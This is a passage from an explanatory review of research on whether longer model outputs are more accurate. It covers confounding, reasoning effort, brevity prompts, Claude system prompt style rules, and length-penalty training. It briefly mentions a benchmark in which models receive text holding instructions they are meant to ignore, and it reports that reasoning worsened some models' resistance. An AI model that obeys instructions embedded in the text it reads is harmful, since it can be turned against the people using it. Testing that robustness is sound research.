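| All | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Across all 200 answers, the correlation between length and correctness is −0.31, but it is zero among the easy questions alone and among the hard questions alone. Shortening the long answers in this example would not raise accuracy, though someone who saw only the bottom row might expect it to. Difficulty is a confounder, a third factor that affects both length and correctness.

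Comparing several responses to the same problem controls for differences between problems, but some attempts still go worse than others. *Re²* (2026) had a model answer each problem 128 times and found that longer responses were less accurate even among those to the same problem. Reading them showed that the long ones were usually long because the model had made a serious mistake early on, such as choosing the wrong approach, from which it seldom recovered.

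Length is a stronger sign of failure in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides each model's responses to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, into ten groups by length. For DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its output, an unusually long response was a sign of failure. For Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Thinking, 84.4% of the longest tenth were still correct, only a few points below its best group. That model reasons at length on almost everything, so a long response is weaker evidence of failure.

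### Comparing responses that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, dealt with these bad starts by comparing only responses that took the same approach. ("Chain of thought" means written-out reasoning.) They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then looked for pairs of responses from one model that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

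In the problem of the six apple trees, two responses might both set up the equation 45d = 990. One solves it in two lines, while the other explains each step and checks d = 22 in the equation. These would count as a pair because they use the same plan. A response that guessed numbers until the total came to 990 would have a different plan.

The team masked the numbers so that a language model could judge whether the plans matched without comparing results. For the school word problems of GSM8K, a program first checked that both responses combined the same arithmetic operations in the same structure. Both responses were the model's own unedited text.

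In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B with thinking on, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. With the plan held fixed, the relationship was about zero. The table shows how much more accurate the longer response was on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judging as a check.

| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
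| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill models | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Models without reasoning | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

Longer answers improved accuracy in only a few cases. DeepSeek's distilled models gained on both MATH-500 and GSM8K. Other models trained from the same base with the same recipe did not, so Wang and Reid treat the gain as a quirk of the models DeepSeek released. Some non-reasoning models also gained on GSM8K, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points. On MATH-500, length either made no difference to non-reasoning models or hurt them slightly, depending on the judge.

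The team had a model sort the extra text into ten kinds without telling it which responses were correct. Checking was more common when the longer response was right and the shorter one wrong than in the reverse case, but restatement and elaboration were not. In DeepSeek's models, this checking included testing a result by substitution and verifying earlier steps, and in the independently trained models it included verifying steps. In the apple-tree example, putting 22 back into the equation could catch an error, but describing the trees again could not. This part of the evidence is only a correlation, and a model may do more checking on attempts that are already going well.

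A separate experiment tested length more directly by giving six models written-out reasoning for a problem and having them finish the answer. Padding a concise version of the reasoning with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. A version of similar length that spelled out the actual steps scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded one on every model.

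Fuller wording may still help a little even when the steps are the same. When researchers rewrote models' reasoning in short and long versions, models typically scored 1 to 4 points higher with the long version. Results varied by task, and one Qwen3 model scored about 20 points lower with the long version on a coin-flip puzzle. The researchers had masked the numbers in both versions to stop the model from copying the answer, and a stricter form of masking roughly tripled the long version's benefit on arithmetic tests. Fuller wording probably helps more when the numbers are missing, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary use.

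Wang and Reid's main comparison shows that writing more about a given plan rarely helps. Because the comparison fixes the plan, it can't measure what a model gains by using the extra room to abandon a bad plan and try another, which is one of the main ways longer reasoning could help.

### Wordiness as a sign of uncertainty

People often talk more when they are unsure of an answer, and an older study, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024), found something similar in language models. It tested 14 models on questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. The models were told to be as concise as possible, using a single phrase if they could, and any response of more than three tokens counted as verbose.

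GPT-4 broke the instruction in about half of its responses. Averaged across the five sets of questions, the rate ranged from 14% for Llama 3 70B to 74% for Mistral 7B. Some responses gave no specific answer. For example, when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, a model replied "It is very large". Others listed several possibilities. When asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny.

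The verbose responses were less accurate, by about 28 points on a set of questions about research papers. The score was the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response, which should have favoured longer responses. Uncertainty was also higher for the verbose responses on all five sets of questions. The team measured it for open models by how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and for closed models by how much repeated answers to the same question differed.

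Zhang and colleagues did not separate easy questions from hard ones, so their result does not show that wordiness caused the errors. Uncertainty more likely caused both the wordiness and the errors. If so, forcing a three-word answer when a model is uncertain would hide a warning sign without making the answer more accurate. The models they tested are also several generations old, and newer ones may show uncertainty differently.

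### When more reasoning causes mistakes

Researchers have to vary length to find out whether length itself does harm. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by asking models for different amounts of reasoning. In a second test, they let the models decide how much to reason, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Early mistakes can distort the results of the second test.

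One almost trivial task was to count the fruits when a user had an apple and an orange. The prompt also contained irrelevant statements about probability, but the answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was Python code, accuracy fell to about 80%. In its reasoning, the model considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

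DeepSeek R1's results show why the two tests should be considered separately. With five distractions, when the model chose its own response length, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. There was no similar fall when the team set the amount of reasoning. The distractions probably misled the model in some attempts and also made those attempts longer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both tests, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning made its answers less accurate.

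In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Giving the model examples of students and their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, and they saw no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with more reasoning on the Python version of the counting task. The results show that extra reasoning can make some models less accurate on some tasks, but they don't show how often this happens in normal use.

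The link between length and accuracy seems to depend heavily on whether the prompt contains misleading material. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats the test in which models choose their own length. Without misleading material, longer responses were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. When it was added, longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. Early mistakes may explain some of the decline.

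Switching reasoning on or off gives a cleaner comparison. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) gave models text containing instructions they were supposed to ignore. Reasoning made small and medium-sized Qwen3 models worse at ignoring them, but it helped three Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token.

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes an experiment in which software forces a model to continue by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait". Accuracy rises at first, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. The paper also cites cases in which a model reached the right answer, doubted it and changed to a wrong one.

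### Where more reasoning helps

The gains are clearest on hard maths. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its September 2026 model, compares the model's scores at different effort settings on eight reasoning benchmarks. Raising the effort increased accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6% on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very difficult competition problems, and no benchmark score fell. Because the questions were the same at each setting, their difficulty cannot explain the difference.

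The gains were much smaller where the model already did well, at 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond's science questions and 2.6 on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. *Exstill* (2026) summarises the results: raising the effort from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek's scale lifted the average over the eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. It also reports a modest gain on harder coding work. On Z.ai's own coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 rose from 31.4% at high effort to 34.5% at max, while its output grew from about 50,000 to 75,000 tokens per task.

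*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a study of 35 hard problems from 2026 mathematical olympiads, helps explain why extra reasoning can be so valuable on such problems when it did so little in Wang and Reid's pairs. The study separates finding a strategy from carrying it out. To measure the second step alone, the researchers gave models a sketch of a working strategy, at most 25 words long, and tested whether they could complete the proof. For the GPT models, more computing soon stopped improving this step, so most of the benefit of longer work came from finding a strategy. Wang and Reid's method removes that benefit. However, Claude Opus also got better at carrying out a strategy with more computing, so the finding that length hardly matters once the plan is fixed may not hold on very hard problems.

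Whether extra reasoning helps also depends on the question. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sorted maths questions by how often three small Qwen3 models solved them.

| How often the model solved the question | Relation between length and accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than 75% of the time | Almost none, with a slight drop for very long responses |
| More than 25% and up to 75% | Accuracy peaks at or just below the average length of the model's correct responses |
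| 25% or less | Almost none, with low accuracy at every length |

The results are flat partly because accuracy has little room to change on questions that a model nearly always or almost never solves. On the questions in between, which are more informative, very short and very long responses were both less accurate, though the long ones may again include attempts that had already gone wrong.

He and colleagues therefore also trained one of the models to write less. Accuracy rose on a notable share of the questions in the middle group, so some of the original reasoning on those questions had been harmful. When they instead rewarded a model for length, it wrote more, but the added text became increasingly repetitive later in training.

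Higher reasoning effort improves accuracy less reliably when a model works as an agent. DeepSeek found that higher effort always made coding sessions longer, and that accuracy rose overall but sometimes plateaued or dipped. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested four models on interactive CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), and higher effort helped only some of them. The stronger models saved more of their thinking for the hardest tasks but did not think more in total. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of AI agents.

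Raising reasoning effort usually improves accuracy on hard maths or coding problems that the model has some chance of solving. But when two responses come from the same model at the same setting, the one with longer hidden reasoning is more likely to be wrong, probably because the model ran into trouble. Similarly, patients who receive more treatment may be sicker than others even though the treatment works.

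### The length of the visible answer

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested whether models that reason in the visible answer can make it worse by writing too much. Hakim ran 31 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 (7.7%), small models did better than large ones.

Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt: the ordinary prompt, one asking for a brief response (for example, a maths solution in under 50 words), and one asking for the answer alone.

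| Prompt | Accuracy of small models | Accuracy of large models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% |

Asking for brief responses cut the large models' typical response from 197 to 78 tokens and raised their accuracy by 26 points. On two of the benchmarks, the large models overtook the small ones. They went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead on GSM8K, and from 27.3 behind to 15.9 ahead on science and maths questions from MMLU. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the small models' lead grew slightly, perhaps because the large models needed the space to connect facts from different sentences.

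The true effect is probably much smaller than 26 points. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, and some of those failures must have been bad luck with a particular prompt. The models ran without randomness, so the ordinary prompt would reproduce the same unlucky answers, while almost any change of wording could change them. This could explain why the large models improved by more than 20 points even when they showed no working. The reversals are also based on few problems, 13 from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU.

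The scoring may have helped the short responses too. Responses could not exceed 512 tokens, so some long ones may have been cut off before giving an answer. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap between small and large models an upper bound, partly because the large models in this test were especially prone to this. Running the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems would show whether brevity helps in general or only on questions selected for failure. With ordinary prompts, large models did better than small ones on 48% of the full set.

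A medical study found almost no link between length and correctness. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, first without and then with a report of relevant evidence. They defined separate length measures for the explanatory reasoning and the final summary, but their reported results use the total number of tokens in each response.

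| Condition | Median tokens, correct responses | Median tokens, incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 280 | 256 |
| Question with evidence report | 660 | 668 |

The effect sizes are tiny. With the question alone, a randomly chosen correct response would be longer than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 52% of the time. With the evidence report, there was no detectable difference in length between correct and incorrect responses.

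However, Farajiamiri and colleagues pooled the responses of all 34 models, which could hide relationships that run in opposite directions. If better models tend to write more, correct responses would be longer on average. But if each model also writes more on questions that are hard for it, incorrect responses would be longer, and the two effects could cancel out. The finding that length did not indicate whether a response was correct is more useful to someone who reads answers from many different models than to someone trying to improve a particular one.

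The studies of visible text also score only the final choice or number. A longer answer contains more statements, and each one can be wrong. If every statement had a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with five statements would be free of errors 90% of the time, but one with 30 statements only 55%. A model could therefore give the right diagnosis and still mislead the reader elsewhere in the answer.

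A longer visible answer can be more accurate when the model is still solving the problem as it writes. If the model has no reasoning stage, cutting its answer to a bare result can remove useful steps, as the small models' drop from 84.4% to 69.5% suggests. A reasoning model has usually solved the problem before it starts its answer, so more explanation is unlikely to improve the result, although a short check can help the reader verify it. None of these studies gives readers a reason to trust the longer of two visible answers, though people tend to be more confident in longer explanations.

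## Can answers be made shorter or plainer without losing quality?

Removing the extra length or density from a model's answers is one way to test whether their quality depends on it. Users can ask for shorter or plainer answers, and developers can also train the model to give them. The effect on quality depends partly on whether the cut text helped the model reach its answer or came afterwards.

### Asking for plainer prose

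According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model uses few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon, but its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks.

To reduce mannered prose, Anthropic suggests a paragraph that users can add to their request. The paragraph defines the term and gives "a dial worth turning" as an example, with "a parameter worth varying" as the plain alternative. It also explains that such phrases make the reader work harder and that metaphors bring in associations the writer did not choose. It ends with an instruction to use a literal phrase wherever one is available. Anthropic says the one-line request "Please remove all mannered prose" also tends to work.

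A model can follow the instruction "be concise" by deleting words while keeping every metaphor. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, notes that "be concise" sets a goal without identifying which phrases to remove or what to replace them with. The invented example below shows the difference between cutting words and removing metaphors.

| Version | Sentence | Words |
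|---|---|---|
| Original | The new booking page is the quiet engine of the clinic's mornings, lifting a weight that the phone lines had long struggled to carry. | 24 |
| Shortened | The booking page, the clinic's quiet morning engine, lifts the phone lines' weight. | 13 |
| Mannered prose removed | In the mornings, most patients now book online, so fewer calls go unanswered. | 13 |

Both edits have 13 words, but the reader learns what changed at the clinic only from the second. Writing the second also requires knowing what happened with the patients and the phone lines, which "engine" and "weight" leave out. A model without those facts can only delete the metaphor or invent something to replace it.

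In the earlier guide to Fable 5, Anthropic recommends shortening an answer by leaving out details that would not change what the reader does next. It warns against compressing the sentences themselves and says readability matters more than concision.

Anthropic gives no figures for how either instruction affects the prose. It does report a result for a similar instruction about code, which tells Fable 5.1 not to add fixes and tests that nobody asked for. That instruction substantially reduced these additions, with no measurable change in how often the model completed its task.

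General requests for brevity have had mixed results. They helped the large models on Hakim's selected problems but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate on AlpacaEval. Such requests don't specify what to cut, so the model may leave out something useful.

### Style rules in Claude's system prompts

Anthropic also gives Claude style instructions in the system prompts for its website and mobile apps. It publishes these prompts, so outsiders can compare the June version for Fable 5 (*Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5*, 2026) with the September version for Fable 5.1 (*System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

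| Subject | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Casual replies can be short, but there is no general rule | Keep responses brief, and summarise unless the person asks for depth |
| Lists | Only on request or when essential, and never in reports or explanations unless requested | On request, or when they help with clarity |
| Wording | No rule about particular words | Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and make every word add something |
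| Reply after using tools | No rule | Give the answer in one or two sentences, without repeating earlier text |

The old rule on lists may have made the prose denser. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, argues that Fable 5 and Opus 5 packed short, list-like points into dense paragraphs, partly because of the system prompt. Separate points are easy to scan in a list, but if the model has to put them in a paragraph and doesn't explain how they relate, the reader has to work it out.

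The rule cannot be the whole cause. Anthropic's *System prompts* shows that earlier Claude models had nearly the same rule for reports and explanations. Graphite also gave every model the same prompt, without Claude's consumer instructions, and still found mannered prose in Opus 5's articles. But an old rule could affect a newer model more strongly if the newer model follows instructions more literally. Similarly, Breunig suggests that Anthropic may have removed the Fable 5 prompt's recommended numbers of web searches because the model followed them too closely. Having readers compare Fable 5's answers with and without the list rule would show how much the rule contributed.

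Banning these words looks like an attempt to correct a habit that training had left in place. jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude system prompts* records that Anthropic had an earlier rule against "genuinely" and "honestly" for its Sonnet models.

The effect of these rules in the apps is hard to measure because the model and the prompt changed together, and because the published prompt is incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt and got a reply describing further instructions that the app adds for particular features. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2's shorter answers with no added system prompt, so Anthropic must have changed the model itself.

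Adding more style rules may not help either. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic found that its newest models work better with shorter prompts and that examples can constrain them.

### The word limit in Claude Code

Anthropic has documented one case in which an instruction to write less made a model's work worse. On April 16, 2026, it told its coding agent, Claude Code, in the system prompt to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in the final response unless the task required more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had found no decline.

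After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

The complaints alone would be weak evidence against the limit, because two other changes had also made Claude Code worse. Anthropic had set a lower default reasoning effort from March 4 to April 7, and a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions between March 26 and April 10. The line-by-line test is better evidence because it isolates the instruction. But Anthropic reports the drop on only one unnamed test and gives no margin of error. It also says that the limit hurt quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

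Anthropic did not report separate results for the two limits. The 25-word limit is the more likely cause, because the model can use its notes between tool calls to record what it has found and plan the next step. If an agent finds that a test fails only on Tuesdays because of how a program handles dates, but leaves that out of its notes to save words, it may later repeat the search or fix the wrong file. The final response comes after the coding, so shortening it cannot break code already written, although it could leave out something the model needs if the user continues the session.

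The company also says that Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems. This fits the result if the model writes much of the extra text while still working on the problem. That would not mean users need a long report at the end.

### Training a model to stop at the answer

Training can target unnecessary text more precisely than a word limit can. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues from Amazon and Pompeu Fabra University trained reasoning models to stop once they had the right answer.

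The first of the method's two stages is supervised fine-tuning on shorter examples, which the team tried making in two ways. In one, they sampled eight responses to each problem and kept the shortest correct one. In the other, they kept the reasoning but cut the explanation after it down to the final answer.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. For a correct response, the reward is:

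reward = reward for correctness and format − (tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens)

If a response has 1,000 tokens and first reaches the right answer at token 600, it loses 0.4. A response that starts with a wrong answer and corrects it at the end loses almost nothing, so the formula still allows correcting mistakes. Wrong responses get no length penalty.

On one competition problem, Qwen3-8B originally reached the right answer, 116, and then checked it seven times. After training on the examples without explanations, and then with reinforcement learning, it gave 116 with no further checks. The table shows the retrained model's average results on seven tests covering maths, science, coding, common sense and long documents.

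| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% | 48.3% | 7,619 | 5,918 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 68.7% | 8,298 | 5,918 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 72.2% | 7,294 | 4,372 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B-Distill | 50.3% | 50.7% | 6,272 | 4,612 |

Rakotonirina and colleagues say in their summary of the main results that responses became 28% shorter and scores fell by 1.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, while responses became 40% shorter and scores fell by 2.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives slightly different drops of 1.2 and 2.6 points, but this does not change the conclusion. Much of the text was unnecessary, though removing it lowered scores slightly in three of the four models.

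The reduction in length also depended on the task. Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500 became 50% shorter with no loss of accuracy, while its responses to coding problems became only 8% shorter. The team trained the models only on maths, which may explain the difference.

These token counts combine the reasoning with the visible answer, but one part of the experiment specifically concerns the visible answer. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B without reinforcement learning, on examples that omitted the closing explanation, made responses 10% shorter on average and left accuracy about the same (70.1%, up from 69.9%).

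A user might still want the explanation. A student who asks how to solve a problem learns little from "116", even though that answer earns full marks on a benchmark. Rakotonirina and colleagues acknowledge that removing the summary may make the output less readable. They found that the explanation did not help the model find the answer, but their tests could not measure whether it helped readers.

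### How a token penalty can remove useful text

During training, a program can check the model's answers against the correct ones. That check isn't available when someone later uses the model, so a model that has learned to stop at its first answer will sometimes stop at a wrong one.

Suppose a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, and a check would correct half of its mistakes without spoiling any right answers. Checking would raise accuracy to 95%. Suppose also that the check adds a tenth to the length of the response, and that a correct answer earns 1. Under the Amazon formula, the average rewards would be:

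| Behaviour | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first answer | 90% | 0.90 |
| Always check | 95% | 0.87 |

When the first answer was already right, checking it lowers the reward by about 0.09. This happens so often that the total loss exceeds the gain from corrected mistakes. Training would therefore discourage checking, even though it makes the model more accurate. The result would reverse if the penalty were smaller, or if the model could identify the answers likely to be wrong and check only those.

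Rakotonirina and colleagues saw a sign of this problem. Their trained models did fewer checks that solve the problem by a different method, which test a result much better than repeating the same calculation. The team says this may affect performance.

A penalty on every token can also make the text cramped. It rewards dropping a word that helps the reader as much as dropping a redundant one, and in the experiment by Clark and colleagues such a penalty led a small model to leave out the optional "that". The Amazon formula puts less pressure on wording because it doesn't penalise a response that stops at its first correct answer, whether that took 500 plain tokens or 300 compressed ones. One version of the first stage chooses the shortest examples, which could still favour terse wording, and the team did not test how easy the results were to read.

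A developer who wants short, readable answers therefore has to reward readability separately or exempt useful text from the length penalty. Anthropic's advice to select content instead of compressing it has the same aim.

### Learning brevity from the training data

A model can also learn to be brief from its training examples, without a penalty for long answers. DatologyAI (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, tested this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. At each of three sizes, the company trained one model on the public dataset MAmmoTH-VL and another on its own curated version. Each pair shared the same starting model and training method. The table gives averages over 20 tests.

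| Model size (parameters) | Tokens, original data | Tokens, curated data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, curated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57.3 | 32.4 | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 2 billion | 55.8 | 42.1 | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| 4 billion | 59.6 | 32.5 | 54.9% | 69.1% |

The curated models wrote 25% to 45% less and scored 12 to 14 points higher. Brevity may not have caused the higher scores, because the curation aimed for data that was correct as well as concise. When DatologyAI used a regression to compare answers of equal length, the curated models were still about 18 points more accurate. A developer can therefore make a model both briefer and better. To isolate the effect of brevity, a team would have to train one model on long versions of correct answers and another on short versions of the same answers.

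Many of the answers were very short, with a median of three tokens for the largest curated model, so the averages are weak evidence about written explanations. Image captions are a better test. At the 2-billion-parameter size, the curated model's captions were 59% shorter but mentioned slightly more of the objects that a caption should include. They also contained 19% fewer mentions of things that were not in the picture, because there was less text. These errors did not become rarer per word, since the text shrank by much more than 19%.

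DatologyAI also compared its models with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which writes out long reasoning by default. It averaged 1,284 tokens and scored 70.4%, only 1.3 points above the curated model, which averaged 32.5 tokens. On most of these tests, a model of this size could do nearly as well without long reasoning. In maths, however, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 17 points higher than the curated model of the same size. The models come from different developers, so reasoning length was not the only difference between them, and DatologyAI has a commercial interest in showing that curation works.

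### Do providers pad answers to sell tokens?

Providers that bill per token earn more from longer responses, which might be why they leave removable text in. However, a provider that wanted to sell more tokens would gain far more from hidden reasoning, which customers cannot inspect, than from wordy prose. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, 100 needless words in a visible answer earn about two-thirds of a cent, while 10,000 needless reasoning tokens earn 50 cents.

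A flat subscription creates the opposite incentive, because the customer pays the same each month and extra tokens add to the provider's computing expenses without directly adding revenue. Usage limits weaken this incentive, since a customer who keeps reaching them may buy a more expensive plan, though they may also switch to a competitor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the company sells the model both by subscription and by the token, so padding built into the model would bring in more money from customers who pay by the token but raise the expense of serving subscribers.

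Anthropic's decisions about Claude Code do not look like an attempt to sell tokens. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort, mainly to reduce delays, and it says the change also helped users get more out of their usage limits. In April it tried to cut the visible text. It reversed the effort change because users wanted more intelligence, and the text change because of the test result. In July, OpenAI told subscribers that changes to GPT-5.6 Sol would use up less of their allowance, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026). This is weaker evidence about length, since a company can also achieve that by running the model more cheaply.

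Anthropic's brevity rule for Fable 5.1 does fit the suspicion, because it applies in the consumer apps, where users do not pay by the token, but not automatically to programmers who do. A more ordinary explanation is that programmers usually write their own system prompts, and Anthropic publishes advice to help them get shorter output. OpenAI also gives them a verbosity setting.

DatologyAI argues against padding by citing the Nous Research finding that closed models use fewer tokens than open ones. It infers that brevity matters most to companies that pay to run their own models. But those companies also charge per token, so their costs and revenue both rise with length. Their models may instead use fewer tokens because the companies are better at training them.

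The change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is stronger evidence against a profit motive for longer visible text. Answers were 43% shorter and tokens were a fifth cheaper, so if token counts fell in line with length, the visible part of an average answer earned about 54% less from a customer paying by the token. The test did not count reasoning, so this does not rule out a profit motive for making reasoning longer. Evidence of deliberate padding would have to come from inside a company, such as training records showing a reward for extra length that did not improve the answers.
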